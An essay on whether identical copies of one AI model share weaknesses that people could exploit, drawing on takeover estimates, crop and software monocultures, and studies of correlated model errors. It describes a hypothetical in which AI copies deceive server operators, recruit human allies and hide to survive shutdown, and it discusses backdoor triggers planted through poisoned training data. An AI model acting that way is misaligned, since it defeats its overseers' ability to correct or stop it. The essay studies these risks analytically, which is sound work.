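# Do identical AI copies share weaknesses that humans could exploit?

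## What is the argument that copies of one AI share one weakness?

Today's AI models consist mostly of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. A developer produces them through training, a long and expensive computation that adjusts the numbers until the model does its tasks well. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can load it many times, and each running process that uses it is a copy, or instance, of the model.

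Copies do not all behave alike, because each works from its own context, meaning the instructions, messages, files and memory available to it. One copy may be repairing a payroll program while another translates a contract. Most systems also add a little randomness to the choice of each word, so two copies with the same context can still give different answers. But every copy has the same weights, including any mistakes that training put into them. A shared flaw is a weakness that comes from the common weights or training and is therefore present in every copy. A copy still works normally while nothing in its context triggers the flaw, and that may be for as long as it runs.

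The argument is that because the copies are identical, a weakness people find in one is probably in all of them. A single discovery might then let people stop or mislead the whole population, much as one disease can spread through a field of identical crops. This is a reply to some writers on AI risk, who hold that a huge population of identical copies, working closely together, could overpower humanity.

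### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of such a population in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing an AI would need in order to do human intellectual work. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

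10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computing that training took to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research cheaper ways to run themselves. He thinks their population could quickly reach billions.

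The inputs are rough. Karnofsky picked values that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate for running compute and keeping his figure for training compute would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. He notes that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger population than his, but at a later date. A tenfold error in either direction would still leave a very large workforce, so the exact figure matters less than it seems to.

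The argument depends more on other assumptions. Training has to take far more computing power than running, or there would be no surplus hardware to fill with copies. Each copy has to be about as able as a skilled person working remotely. The copies also have to act together against people. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose this, without trying to show it in this essay, and works out what would follow. Finally, the copies have to survive an attempt to switch them off. Karnofsky argues at length that they could recruit human allies, rent property through them, deceive the companies that run the servers and spread themselves over many hidden sites.

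Karnofsky also assumes, as a simplification, that the first human-level AI is a single system from a single training run. He says in a footnote that Cotra's report does not literally predict this. His argument hardly depends on whether the 300 million AIs are identical, but the reply depends on it heavily, because AIs from twenty unrelated training runs would have no single flaw to find, or at least no obvious one.

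Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a smaller number in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects that the hardware used to train a very powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, a figure he matches to the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He also allows that groups of copies might receive extra training for particular tasks, so his copies would not all be identical either.

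The number of copies running today is smaller still. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, though it covers only one platform inside one company and leaves out every customer. The agents may also include several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, so they may not all be copies of one model. Anthropic also disclosed that its monitoring system screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported. A copy's behaviour therefore depends partly on systems outside its weights, which its operator can change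 without retraining the model.

### Why sameness might cancel numbers

The size of a group is a good measure of its strength when its members fail independently. Suppose that each of 300 million copies has a 1 percent chance of failing at some task. If the failures are independent, about 3 million copies fail, give or take a few thousand, and the other 297 million succeed. Suppose instead that the copies are so alike that they all fail or all succeed. The average number of failures is still 3 million, but there is a 99 percent chance that no copies fail and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. Failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent are called correlated failures, and the second case is the most extreme example.

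That trade-off might be acceptable if tasks arrived at random. But someone who wants the copies to fail will look for the one case in a hundred where they do, and can repeat it once they find it.

Karnofsky's answer to the threat of shutdown does not cover a shared weakness. Copies hidden in many buildings are safer from an attack on any one building, but they all run the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is in every copy. This is the most persuasive form of the reply, but it gives people a real advantage only if five things are all true.

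1. The copies share the flaw. A mistake that depends on one copy's instructions or memory belongs to that copy alone.
2. People can find it. A flaw that nobody discovers protects nobody, and the copies may be looking too.
3. An attack can reach most of the copies. Many of them may never read anything that an outsider has written.
4. The attack does real damage. Making a copy give a silly answer is a long way from making it stop work, reveal a plan or act against the other copies.
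5. The damage comes before a patch, meaning any change that stops the attack: retraining, a filter on what the copies read, or a replacement model. The time between the first use of a flaw and the moment when every copy has the patch is the exposure window.

All five conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is about 3 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and they apply to one attempt to exploit one flaw. People might try many times. Twenty independent attempts at 3 percent each would have a nearly even chance of at least one success, but the attempts would probably not be independent. Defenders learn from a failed attack what to guard against. And if the attacks fail for a common reason, such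 as the attackers having no way to get a message to the copies, trying a different flaw would not help.

The conditions are also hard to meet together. An attack that reaches every copy at once is hard to hide, so it may have to do all its damage on the first day. A quiet attack on a few copies can last longer, but it leaves the rest unaffected.

### Three kinds of flaw

"Shared flaw" covers weaknesses that work quite differently, and the five conditions bear on them unequally.

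Copies of one model share its blind spots, so none of them notices the resulting errors. If a model has learned a wrong rule about leap years, one copy might write a scheduling program containing the error, and ten other copies might review the program and all approve it. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, which discusses systems built from several AI agents, argues that adding more agents does not help catch a flaw they all share. It raises this as a risk for businesses that mistake a panel of such reviewers for an independent check.

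Simply Curious' *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* (2026) describes a blogger's informal attempt to get varied opinions out of one model. Turning up the randomness produced copies that "thought exactly alike". Rewording the questions left the same mistakes in place, and telling the model to answer as a scientist or some other character did not help. Asking in different languages did produce different mistakes. This is one hobby experiment, so it is weak evidence. But if the language result holds up, a change of context can sometimes help a copy avoid a mistake it would otherwise make, and a shared flaw need not cause the same failure in every context.

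An adversarial input is one that someone designs to make a model fail. Unlike a blind spot, it can expose a failure that might never have come up in ordinary use. Delegation Risk Framework's *Foundation Model Monoculture* gives a hypothetical example in which three banks use the same model to detect fraud. An attacker works out how to get a fraudulent payment past the model at one bank, and the same method then works at the other two. The example assumes that the banks' different instructions and data make no difference, which would have to be tested.

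A hidden trigger is a condition, left in the weights by training, that switches the model from its normal behaviour to another. Suppose somebody tampers with the training data so that the model stops work whenever a certain odd phrase appears. Every copy would pass its tests and do its job until it met the phrase. A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. Amodei warns that problems that arise in training may not show up in testing or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently under different circumstances. His concern is a model that turns against people, rather than one that people can switch off, but the mechanism is similar because in both cases the weights contain a behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal.

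People can exploit a blind spot without sending the copies anything. They only have to act where the copies fail to look, and the question is whether such an oversight can do enough harm. An adversarial input has to get into the context of each copy it is meant to affect, so delivering it depends on what the copies read and who can write to them. If someone planted a trigger, that person already knows it, while everyone else, including the copies, may have almost no chance of coming across it. Nobody has that advantage with a trigger that arose by accident.

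### Who has made the argument

Several works on minds that can be copied come close to this reply without stating it. Karnofsky answers objections about warning signs, switching off the servers, a balance of power between many AIs, and AIs without bodies, but none about a weakness that copies share.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer could do that a human cannot. The advantages he lists include making copies and "perfect co-operation" between copies that have the same goals and no interests of their own to protect. He does not list shared flaws as a disadvantage, partly because the paper is a survey of advantages. He does mention one drawback of copying, which is that copies that co-operate no better than humans might drive their own wages down to the cost of their hardware. He also imagines a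 population that hands over nearly all of its skills to a very small number of common modules. He presents this as a gain in efficiency, but it would also give minds that began quite different from one another the same points of failure.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that sameness has drawbacks. He was responding to a paper by Carl Shulman about emulations, which are human minds scanned and run as software. Shulman proposed that groups of copied emulations could act as "superorganisms", with each copy working for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, so that no copy's loyalties had time to drift. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that relying on a single version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at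 every particular job than a specialist. He also doubted that shared values are easy to maintain or that coordination needs them as much as Shulman thought. These objections concern output and organisation, and Hanson does not mention that an enemy could exploit the sameness. Under Shulman's scheme, though, a flaw in the saved state would come back with every fresh copy.

Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations, discusses theft as a security risk. Most emulations fear that somebody will steal and run a copy of them, which could mean torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The summary does not mention that a thief could also experiment on a stolen copy in private until it broke, then use the result against all the others. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, quotes a passage in which Hanson says that clans of copies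 may discourage open disagreement among their members in order to stay united. Such a clan would be slow to learn of a problem that only one member had noticed.

A 2024 survey of AI safety problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues comes closest to stating both sides. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI risks, quotes it under the heading *Foundationality May Cause Correlated Failures*. Training is so expensive that many deployed systems share similar or identical learned components. This may be "a blessing and a curse", because the similarity could help the systems co-operate but could also make them fail together. The passage doesn't discuss people deliberately causing such a failure to defend humanity.

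The parts of this argument appear in works written for other purposes, and none of these writers combines the five conditions into a case that people could hold off a hostile population of copies. Two of the sources give reasons for caution about making that case. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a world of human clones, Gwern counts it as a benefit that clones would know their likely failure modes and could predict their health problems. Likewise, the first AI copy to fail would alert the rest to a weakness they shared. Amodei treats correlated failure as a danger to people. He argues that because AI companies use broadly the same training and alignment techniques, those techniques may fail everywhere at once, leaving no well-behaved AIs to keep the others in check. This danger is compatible with the idea that people could exploit a shared weakness, because the two involve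 different failures. If the copies share a flaw in what they want, people face all of them together, and people gain only if the copies also share a flaw in how they perceive or act.

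## What has happened to other populations of identical members?

A monoculture is a population whose members are identical or nearly so, and therefore vulnerable to the same causes of failure. Farmers and computer administrators have relied on monocultures for decades. Three of the worst monoculture failures, one in a crop and two in computers, give some idea of how many members a single shared flaw can affect and how much damage it can do.

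### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers grow most of their corn from hybrid seed, which seed companies make by crossing two different parent lines. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to pull off their pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many companies avoided this work by breeding from plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, carries a few genes of its own, which a plant inherits from its mother. In the Texas type, these genes stop the plant from making working pollen. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the crop had this cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

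AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, warned in the spring of 1970 that nearly all the corn hybrids had the same cytoplasm, even though they came from many different inbred lines. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) describes an earlier, small trial in Wisconsin in which two researchers planted inbred corn that was genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The plants with the Texas type were susceptible to yellow leaf blight, a different disease, and the others were resistant.

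The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight had done little harm in the United States before 1969. Then a new strain, Race T, reached the Corn Belt. Race T makes a toxin that the older strain does not. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, compared the DNA of both strains and found the toxin genes in the same arrangement in every Race T sample, which suggests that the strain arose only once. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that researchers had found the mutation in the Philippines in 1961. Most American corn therefore had the weakness for years before anything in the country exploited it.

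In 1970 the blight spread through the southeastern states between February and June and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Some fields lost nearly everything, but the national loss was much smaller. Bauer puts the harvest about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, below a forecast of 4.8 billion, and says that drought contributed. Pataky (2020) finds that the average yield fell 16 percent from the previous year, mostly because of the blight. AgWeb's figure of 25 percent is well above the other two.

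Almost nine plants in ten had the flaw, but the crop fell short by only about a seventh. Even if the blight caused the whole shortfall, the susceptible plants lost only about 17 percent of their yield on average. Bauer explains that an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and favourable weather, and that the blight would not have spread widely if any of these had been missing. Corn in the dry western part of the Corn Belt had the same flaw as corn in Indiana, but much of it escaped the blight.

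The epidemic also ended quickly. Pataky says that pathologists had identified the cause and a possible remedy by late summer 1970, and that the remedy was in place two years later, after one cycle of seed production. Bauer credits the mild outbreak of 1971 more to a cool, dry summer than to the extra resistant seed that farmers planted. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the breeders were unlucky and did not make a grievous error. That seems fair for the years when they adopted the Texas cytoplasm, since nobody then knew it was susceptible. It is harder to accept for the later 1960s, given the finding in the Philippines.

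### A worm and a faulty update

The Slammer worm, a small program that copied itself from one computer to the next, spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. It exploited a programming error in a Microsoft database program. Many owners did not know they had the program because it came built into other products. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore and colleagues, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at the start, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. It made those machines send out more copies but did them no other direct damage. The resulting traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

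Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and the worm infected only machines whose owners had not installed it, a tiny part of the internet. The "over 90 percent" figure is a share of the machines that still had the flaw and that outsiders could reach.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's software runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error can bring down the whole machine. The update was a routine file of instructions for spotting new attacks. The software had room for 20 items of input, but the new instructions referred to a 21st, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Less than 1 percent of all Windows machines went down, but the disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's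 customers included airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already loaded it kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair these by hand, one at a time. Most of the affected machines were working again within ten days.

Slammer spread by trying addresses at random. CrowdStrike's update went straight to every customer machine that was online, because those machines accepted whatever the company sent. A channel like that gives enormous power to whoever controls it but none to outsiders, so what people could do against AI copies would depend heavily on whether they controlled the channel to them.

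### Experiments with hosts and parasites

Famous disasters are a biased sample because people don't write about monocultures that had an ordinary year. But biologists have also run controlled comparisons. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combines the results of 102 studies. For experiments, it mainly uses the level of parasitism in diverse populations divided by the level in uniform ones. A ratio of 1 would mean diversity makes no difference.

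| Type of study | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | ratio 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Experiments on other hosts | ratio 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| Surveys of natural populations | correlation −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.15 |

Mixing varieties roughly halved disease in crops. In other hosts, mostly invertebrates, diversity cut disease by about a fifth, and the uncertainty interval only just excludes no effect. Natural populations showed no consistent relationship between diversity and disease, although individual surveys found strong positive and strong negative ones.

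Gibson and Nguyen suspect that the crop result is so large because of how researchers built the mixtures. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers already knew which varieties resisted the disease, while in 22 of the 25 studies of other hosts they mixed genotypes without knowing which were resistant. Diversity protects a population to the extent that its members differ in the trait under attack. The corn of 1970 varied a lot, but not in that trait. AI copies with different instructions and memories are in a similar position if the flaw is in their weights and those differences do not affect it.

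The lack of a pattern in the wild also has a plausible explanation. A parasite that does best against the most common type of host gives rare types an advantage, so heavy parasitism can make a population more diverse over time. Surveys would then find some populations that have many parasites because they are uniform, along with some that heavy parasitism has made diverse.

*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) further weakens the general claim that diversity protects against parasites. It re-analyzed 211 comparisons in animals and bacteria from earlier reviews. Diversity reduced parasite success by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect with an interval from 0.02 to 0.57. The effect was statistically significant only for parasites that infect a single host species. *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond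 agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) found diversity protective whatever the parasite's host range, so it is not settled whether host range matters. If the newer result is right, the closest parallel in AI would be that diversity protects against attacks tailored to one model. An attack that works on almost any model would do about as well against a varied population as against a uniform one.

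Paplauskas also tested whether diversity makes outcomes less variable, which is closer to the all-or-nothing failure that makes identical copies worrying. Theory predicts that when hosts and parasites are both uniform, some populations will escape almost untouched and others will suffer badly. Diversity made no difference to variability across the whole dataset, but it did reduce variability among hosts that reproduce asexually, which are the closest thing in the data to copies. This is one positive result from a long list of factors, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

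### The dispute over software monocultures

Computer security specialists took up the farming comparison early. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had helped deal with the Morris worm of 1988, wrote in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989) that the worm infected only a couple of thousand of the network's fifty thousand computers because it could attack only one family of operating systems. He thought it would have disabled every computer if they had all run that system.

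The best-known statement of the case is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by Dan Geer and six other specialists. Nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so a flaw in Windows was present in nearly all of them. *CyberInsecurity* argued that this made Microsoft's dominance a matter of national security as well as competition. It also blamed the company for tying its products so closely together that customers could not easily leave, and called for governments to force it to support rival systems. Microsoft's competitors were among the members of the trade association that published the report, which helps explain why it targeted Microsoft but does not make its argument wrong.

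In a 2010 essay, Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, still accepted that a shared flaw exposes everyone to the same attack, but he now thought the argument had three weaknesses. First, computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, settings and patches, so even very successful worms miss most of their possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and a single system that experts have locked down may be safer than two that ordinary staff look after less well. Third, an organisation that runs two or three systems gets very little of the diversity that protects a wild species, and it gives intruders more places to break in.

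The last objection depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that people can find and use, independently of the other models. If the whole population runs one model, there is a 10 percent chance that an attack can reach every copy. If half the population runs a second model, the chance of disabling both halves falls to 1 percent, but the chance of breaking into at least one rises to 19 percent. People would therefore prefer identical copies if they need to stop nearly all of them, but different models if they only need one copy to reveal a plan.

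Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, both computer scientists, gave a more detailed reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They sorted attacks by what each one exploits:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set the software up. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one good configuration and give it to everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Diversity helps against these, and a computer can supply some of it automatically, for instance by arranging each machine's memory differently.
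- Trust attacks exploit misplaced trust, as when somebody opens a harmful file because it seems to come from a colleague. Neither sameness nor diversity does much about these.

A flaw in a model's weights resembles a software error, so diversity among models should help protect against it. But a forged order that appears to come from an AI's legitimate operator is more like a trust attack, and it might deceive even models that have nothing in common. If such an order works on a million identical copies, it may not be because they are identical.

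### How far the comparison carries over

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging shared algorithms by "a quick analogy with agriculture". They focus on hiring, where critics fear that if every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The runner-up at one firm can also rank first at the next, because the person the first firm hired is no longer applying.

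This is a good reply about jobs, but it does not carry over to attacks. The number of vacancies limits the harm in hiring, but nothing similar limits how many copies of a program can crash at once. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm may make a fault easier to detect and correct, because every outcome traces back to one ranking. They accept that a varied set of algorithms can gather more information than any one of its members, although combining the whole set into one shared algorithm would recover that benefit, if this could be done in practice. The worry closest to an attack is that a shared algorithm is too easy to game, and here they find that considerations of individual control count both for and against using one.

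The comparison with crops is weakest on where attacks come from. A fungus reproduces and mutates on its own, so a large uniform crop gives it an enormous number of chances to produce a strain that can infect the crop. By contrast, someone has to find a flaw in a model's weights and exploit it. In this respect, monoculture is less dangerous for AI than the Texas cytoplasm case suggests, unless an attack could spread from one copy to another as Slammer did. However, a human attacker can plan in a way a fungus cannot. Race T spread when the weather suited it, but an attacker could keep a discovery secret, test it on a single copy and choose when to use it on the rest.

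Crops also cannot repair themselves. In 1970 people had to diagnose the disease and grow new seed, and they could do so only because some corn with normal cytoplasm remained. AI copies might diagnose a fault on their own and change what they read or switch to other weights, perhaps within hours. Because they are identical, one correction would work for all of them. But they would need some part of the system that the fault had not damaged. When CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows machines, a correction was available, but the machines could not stay running long enough to download it. Copies with a shared blind spot might be worse off, because none of them would detect the need for repair.

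## How often do copies of one model fail on the same inputs?

A shared flaw helps people exploit AI copies only if it makes many of them fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for AI agents that are vulnerable to the same inputs because they run on similar models. Copies of one model are the extreme case, but they choose their words with some randomness, so one copy may fail where the next succeeds.

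Researchers can study how often copies fail on the same inputs by giving one model the same problem many times, starting afresh each time. Each attempt is in effect the work of a new copy, so they don't need to run a large population.

### What correlation does to large numbers

Correlation measures how closely the copies' errors go together. It is 0 if knowing that one copy failed doesn't help predict whether another did, and 1 if the copies always fail or succeed together.

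Suppose n copies judge the same question, and their errors have an average correlation of r. If the errors were independent, averaging the judgements would cut their variance, a measure of random scatter, to 1/n of what it is for one copy. Correlation makes the variance 1 + (n − 1)r times larger than that, because each copy partly repeats the errors of the other n − 1. The copies are therefore worth only this many independent judges:

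effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a million copies with r = 0.5, the effective number is 1,000,000 ÷ 500,000.5, or about two. It cannot exceed 1/r, so another billion copies would add almost nothing. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a population of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent judges.

The effective number is a guide to how far anyone should trust a vote or an average. It does not give the chance that every copy fails. For that, safety engineers use a common-cause model, which they developed for equipment such as backup pumps. Suppose each copy fails with probability p, and a share b of that probability comes from a cause that makes all the copies fail at once. Then:

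chance that all n copies fail ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.001. The second term is 0.000081 for two copies and less than one in a million for three. The chance that every copy fails is therefore about one in a thousand, whether there are three copies or 300 million. If the copies failed independently, three would all fail together one time in a million, and 300 million would almost never all fail together.

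The two formulas can give very different impressions of the same population. In this example the correlation is also about 0.1, so the copies count as at most ten independent judges. But ten independent judges with the same failure rate would all fail together only once in 10^20 cases, while these copies all fail together once in 10^3. That rate applies to ordinary work, and an attacker searching for the common cause could make them fail together much more often.

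### Repeated attempts by one model

For copies that start from the same context, the correlation between their failures (r) depends on how much the failure rate varies from one input to another. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its inputs wrong. It might have only blind spots, so that it always fails on the same tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Then r = 1, and any number of copies judge no better than one. Or its errors might be random, with a 10 percent chance of failure on every input. Then r = 0, and the copies fail independently. An ordinary test would give the model the same score in either case.

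Repeated judgements by the same model are correlated, though not perfectly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven small and medium-sized models to decide whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under each of three sets of instructions. On the main set of questions, the correlation between repeated judgements was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They estimate that even unlimited repetition would give no more information than two independent judgements on those questions, and no more than 3.13 in any condition they tried.

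Other researchers have counted the problems that a model fails on every attempt. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems, whose answers are very hard to guess. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of them in a single run and 46 percent at least once in 32. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 try each of them another 100 times, but all 1,000 attempts failed.

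*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar test that compares a large model, GLM-5.2, with a much smaller one, Tmax-9B, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives results for an older model that tried up to 250 times to fix bugs in real software. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published figures, is the share of single-attempt failures that were on problems the model never solved.

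| Model and task | Attempts | Fails one attempt | Fails every attempt | Share of failures that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 32 | 71% | 54% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repair | 250 | 84% | 44% | 52% |
| Tmax-9B, computer tasks | 32 | 45% | 16% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2, computer tasks | 32 | 27% | 8% | 29% |

This last column is a rough estimate of b in the common-cause model, and every value is well above the 0.1 in the example. The estimates are probably too high, because more attempts would solve a few more problems and some problems may have been impossible. At the time, Epoch AI allowed for faults in 10 percent of its mathematics problems, and its June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of them. These limits also apply to only one set of weights. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the later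 GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the same 290 problems, more than GPT-5 solved in all 32 runs together.

A long run of failures does not prove that success is impossible. If each copy had a 1% chance of solving a problem, 132 copies in a row would still all fail about a quarter of the time, although this would be very unlikely to happen on all ten of the problems that Epoch AI retried. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time would complete the whole proof about once in a thousand attempts.

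Findings differ on how many "impossible" problems are of this kind. *Large Language Monkeys* found that the share of problems solved at least once often kept rising steadily as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that, after enough attempts, additional attempts rarely solved new problems. The results for GPT-5 are closer to the second finding. Both findings could be right for different tasks.

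In a population of 300 million copies, a solution that one copy in a million finds would turn up about 300 times. It would help the other copies only if they could recognise it. They can check a program by running it, or a formal proof with proof-checking software. Without such a check, hundreds of millions of wrong answers would outvote the 300 right ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, majority voting improved little after several hundred attempts, even as more answers were added. Also, an attacker who wants to disable the population may not mind if one copy in a million escapes.

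Many problems fall between blind spots and occasional slips, and a model solves them only sometimes. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one OpenAI model made three attempts at each of 581 tasks, which involved writing a precise statement of what a program should do. It succeeded all three times on 35 percent of tasks, failed all three times on 24 percent, and had mixed results on 41 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 harder mathematics problems. Each run solved six, including four that both solved. If the runs had been independent and every problem equally hard, the expected overlap would have been less than one problem.

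### Changing what the copies are given

Most of these repeated attempts used the same instructions, but copies in real use would be given different ones. A few studies of AI "judges", models that grade or label other material, give some idea of how much the wording of the instructions matters.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for products in online shops. The average correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding new instructions helped much less than adding a new family of models.

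Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five openly available models compare pairs of answers, either by choosing the better one directly or by scoring both and comparing the scores. On the main test set, judges that used the same method were no more correlated than judges that used different ones. A small change to the weights seems to reduce correlation more than a change of method. Two versions of one model, given the same extra training with different random starting points, had error correlations of only 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for unrelated models.

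New information can change a model's results more than new wording can. In Epoch AI's collection of results, a version of ChatGPT that could search the web solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that every earlier model had failed, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about. Similarly, a copy whose files happen to contain the missing fact could succeed where the other copies fail.

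These experiments mostly changed a few lines of instructions or added a search tool. Copies in a working population might have accumulated weeks of different files, notes and conversations. We can't predict well from reworded questions how much this material would change their answers, so the correlations measured so far may be higher than those between copies with very different histories.

### Errors that different models share

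Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, even though they have different weights. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

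When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time in the first collection, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among three wrong options. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often in their errors. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, regardless of who made them. The chance figures are a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others, and people who get an exam question wrong also tend to pick the same plausible answer.

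Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use AI to choose applicants for interview. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas unrelated random rankings would have left out only 0.3 percent. This resembles the floor in the common-cause model, since adding more firms could not eliminate the exclusions. But some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case their low rankings were correct.

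The highest correlation comes from a study of forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He compares this with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

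*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, so these 51 questions account for roughly 16 percent of the average model's errors. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the amount of randomness had almost no effect on how many independent judges the nine models were equivalent to. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

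| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez, one model repeated | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| *SynthAVE*, several models and instructions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro, three companies | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated) |

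The three leading models in the table are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Another study, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), estimates that the five models it used to sort software together provided the equivalent of about 1.6 independent evaluations.

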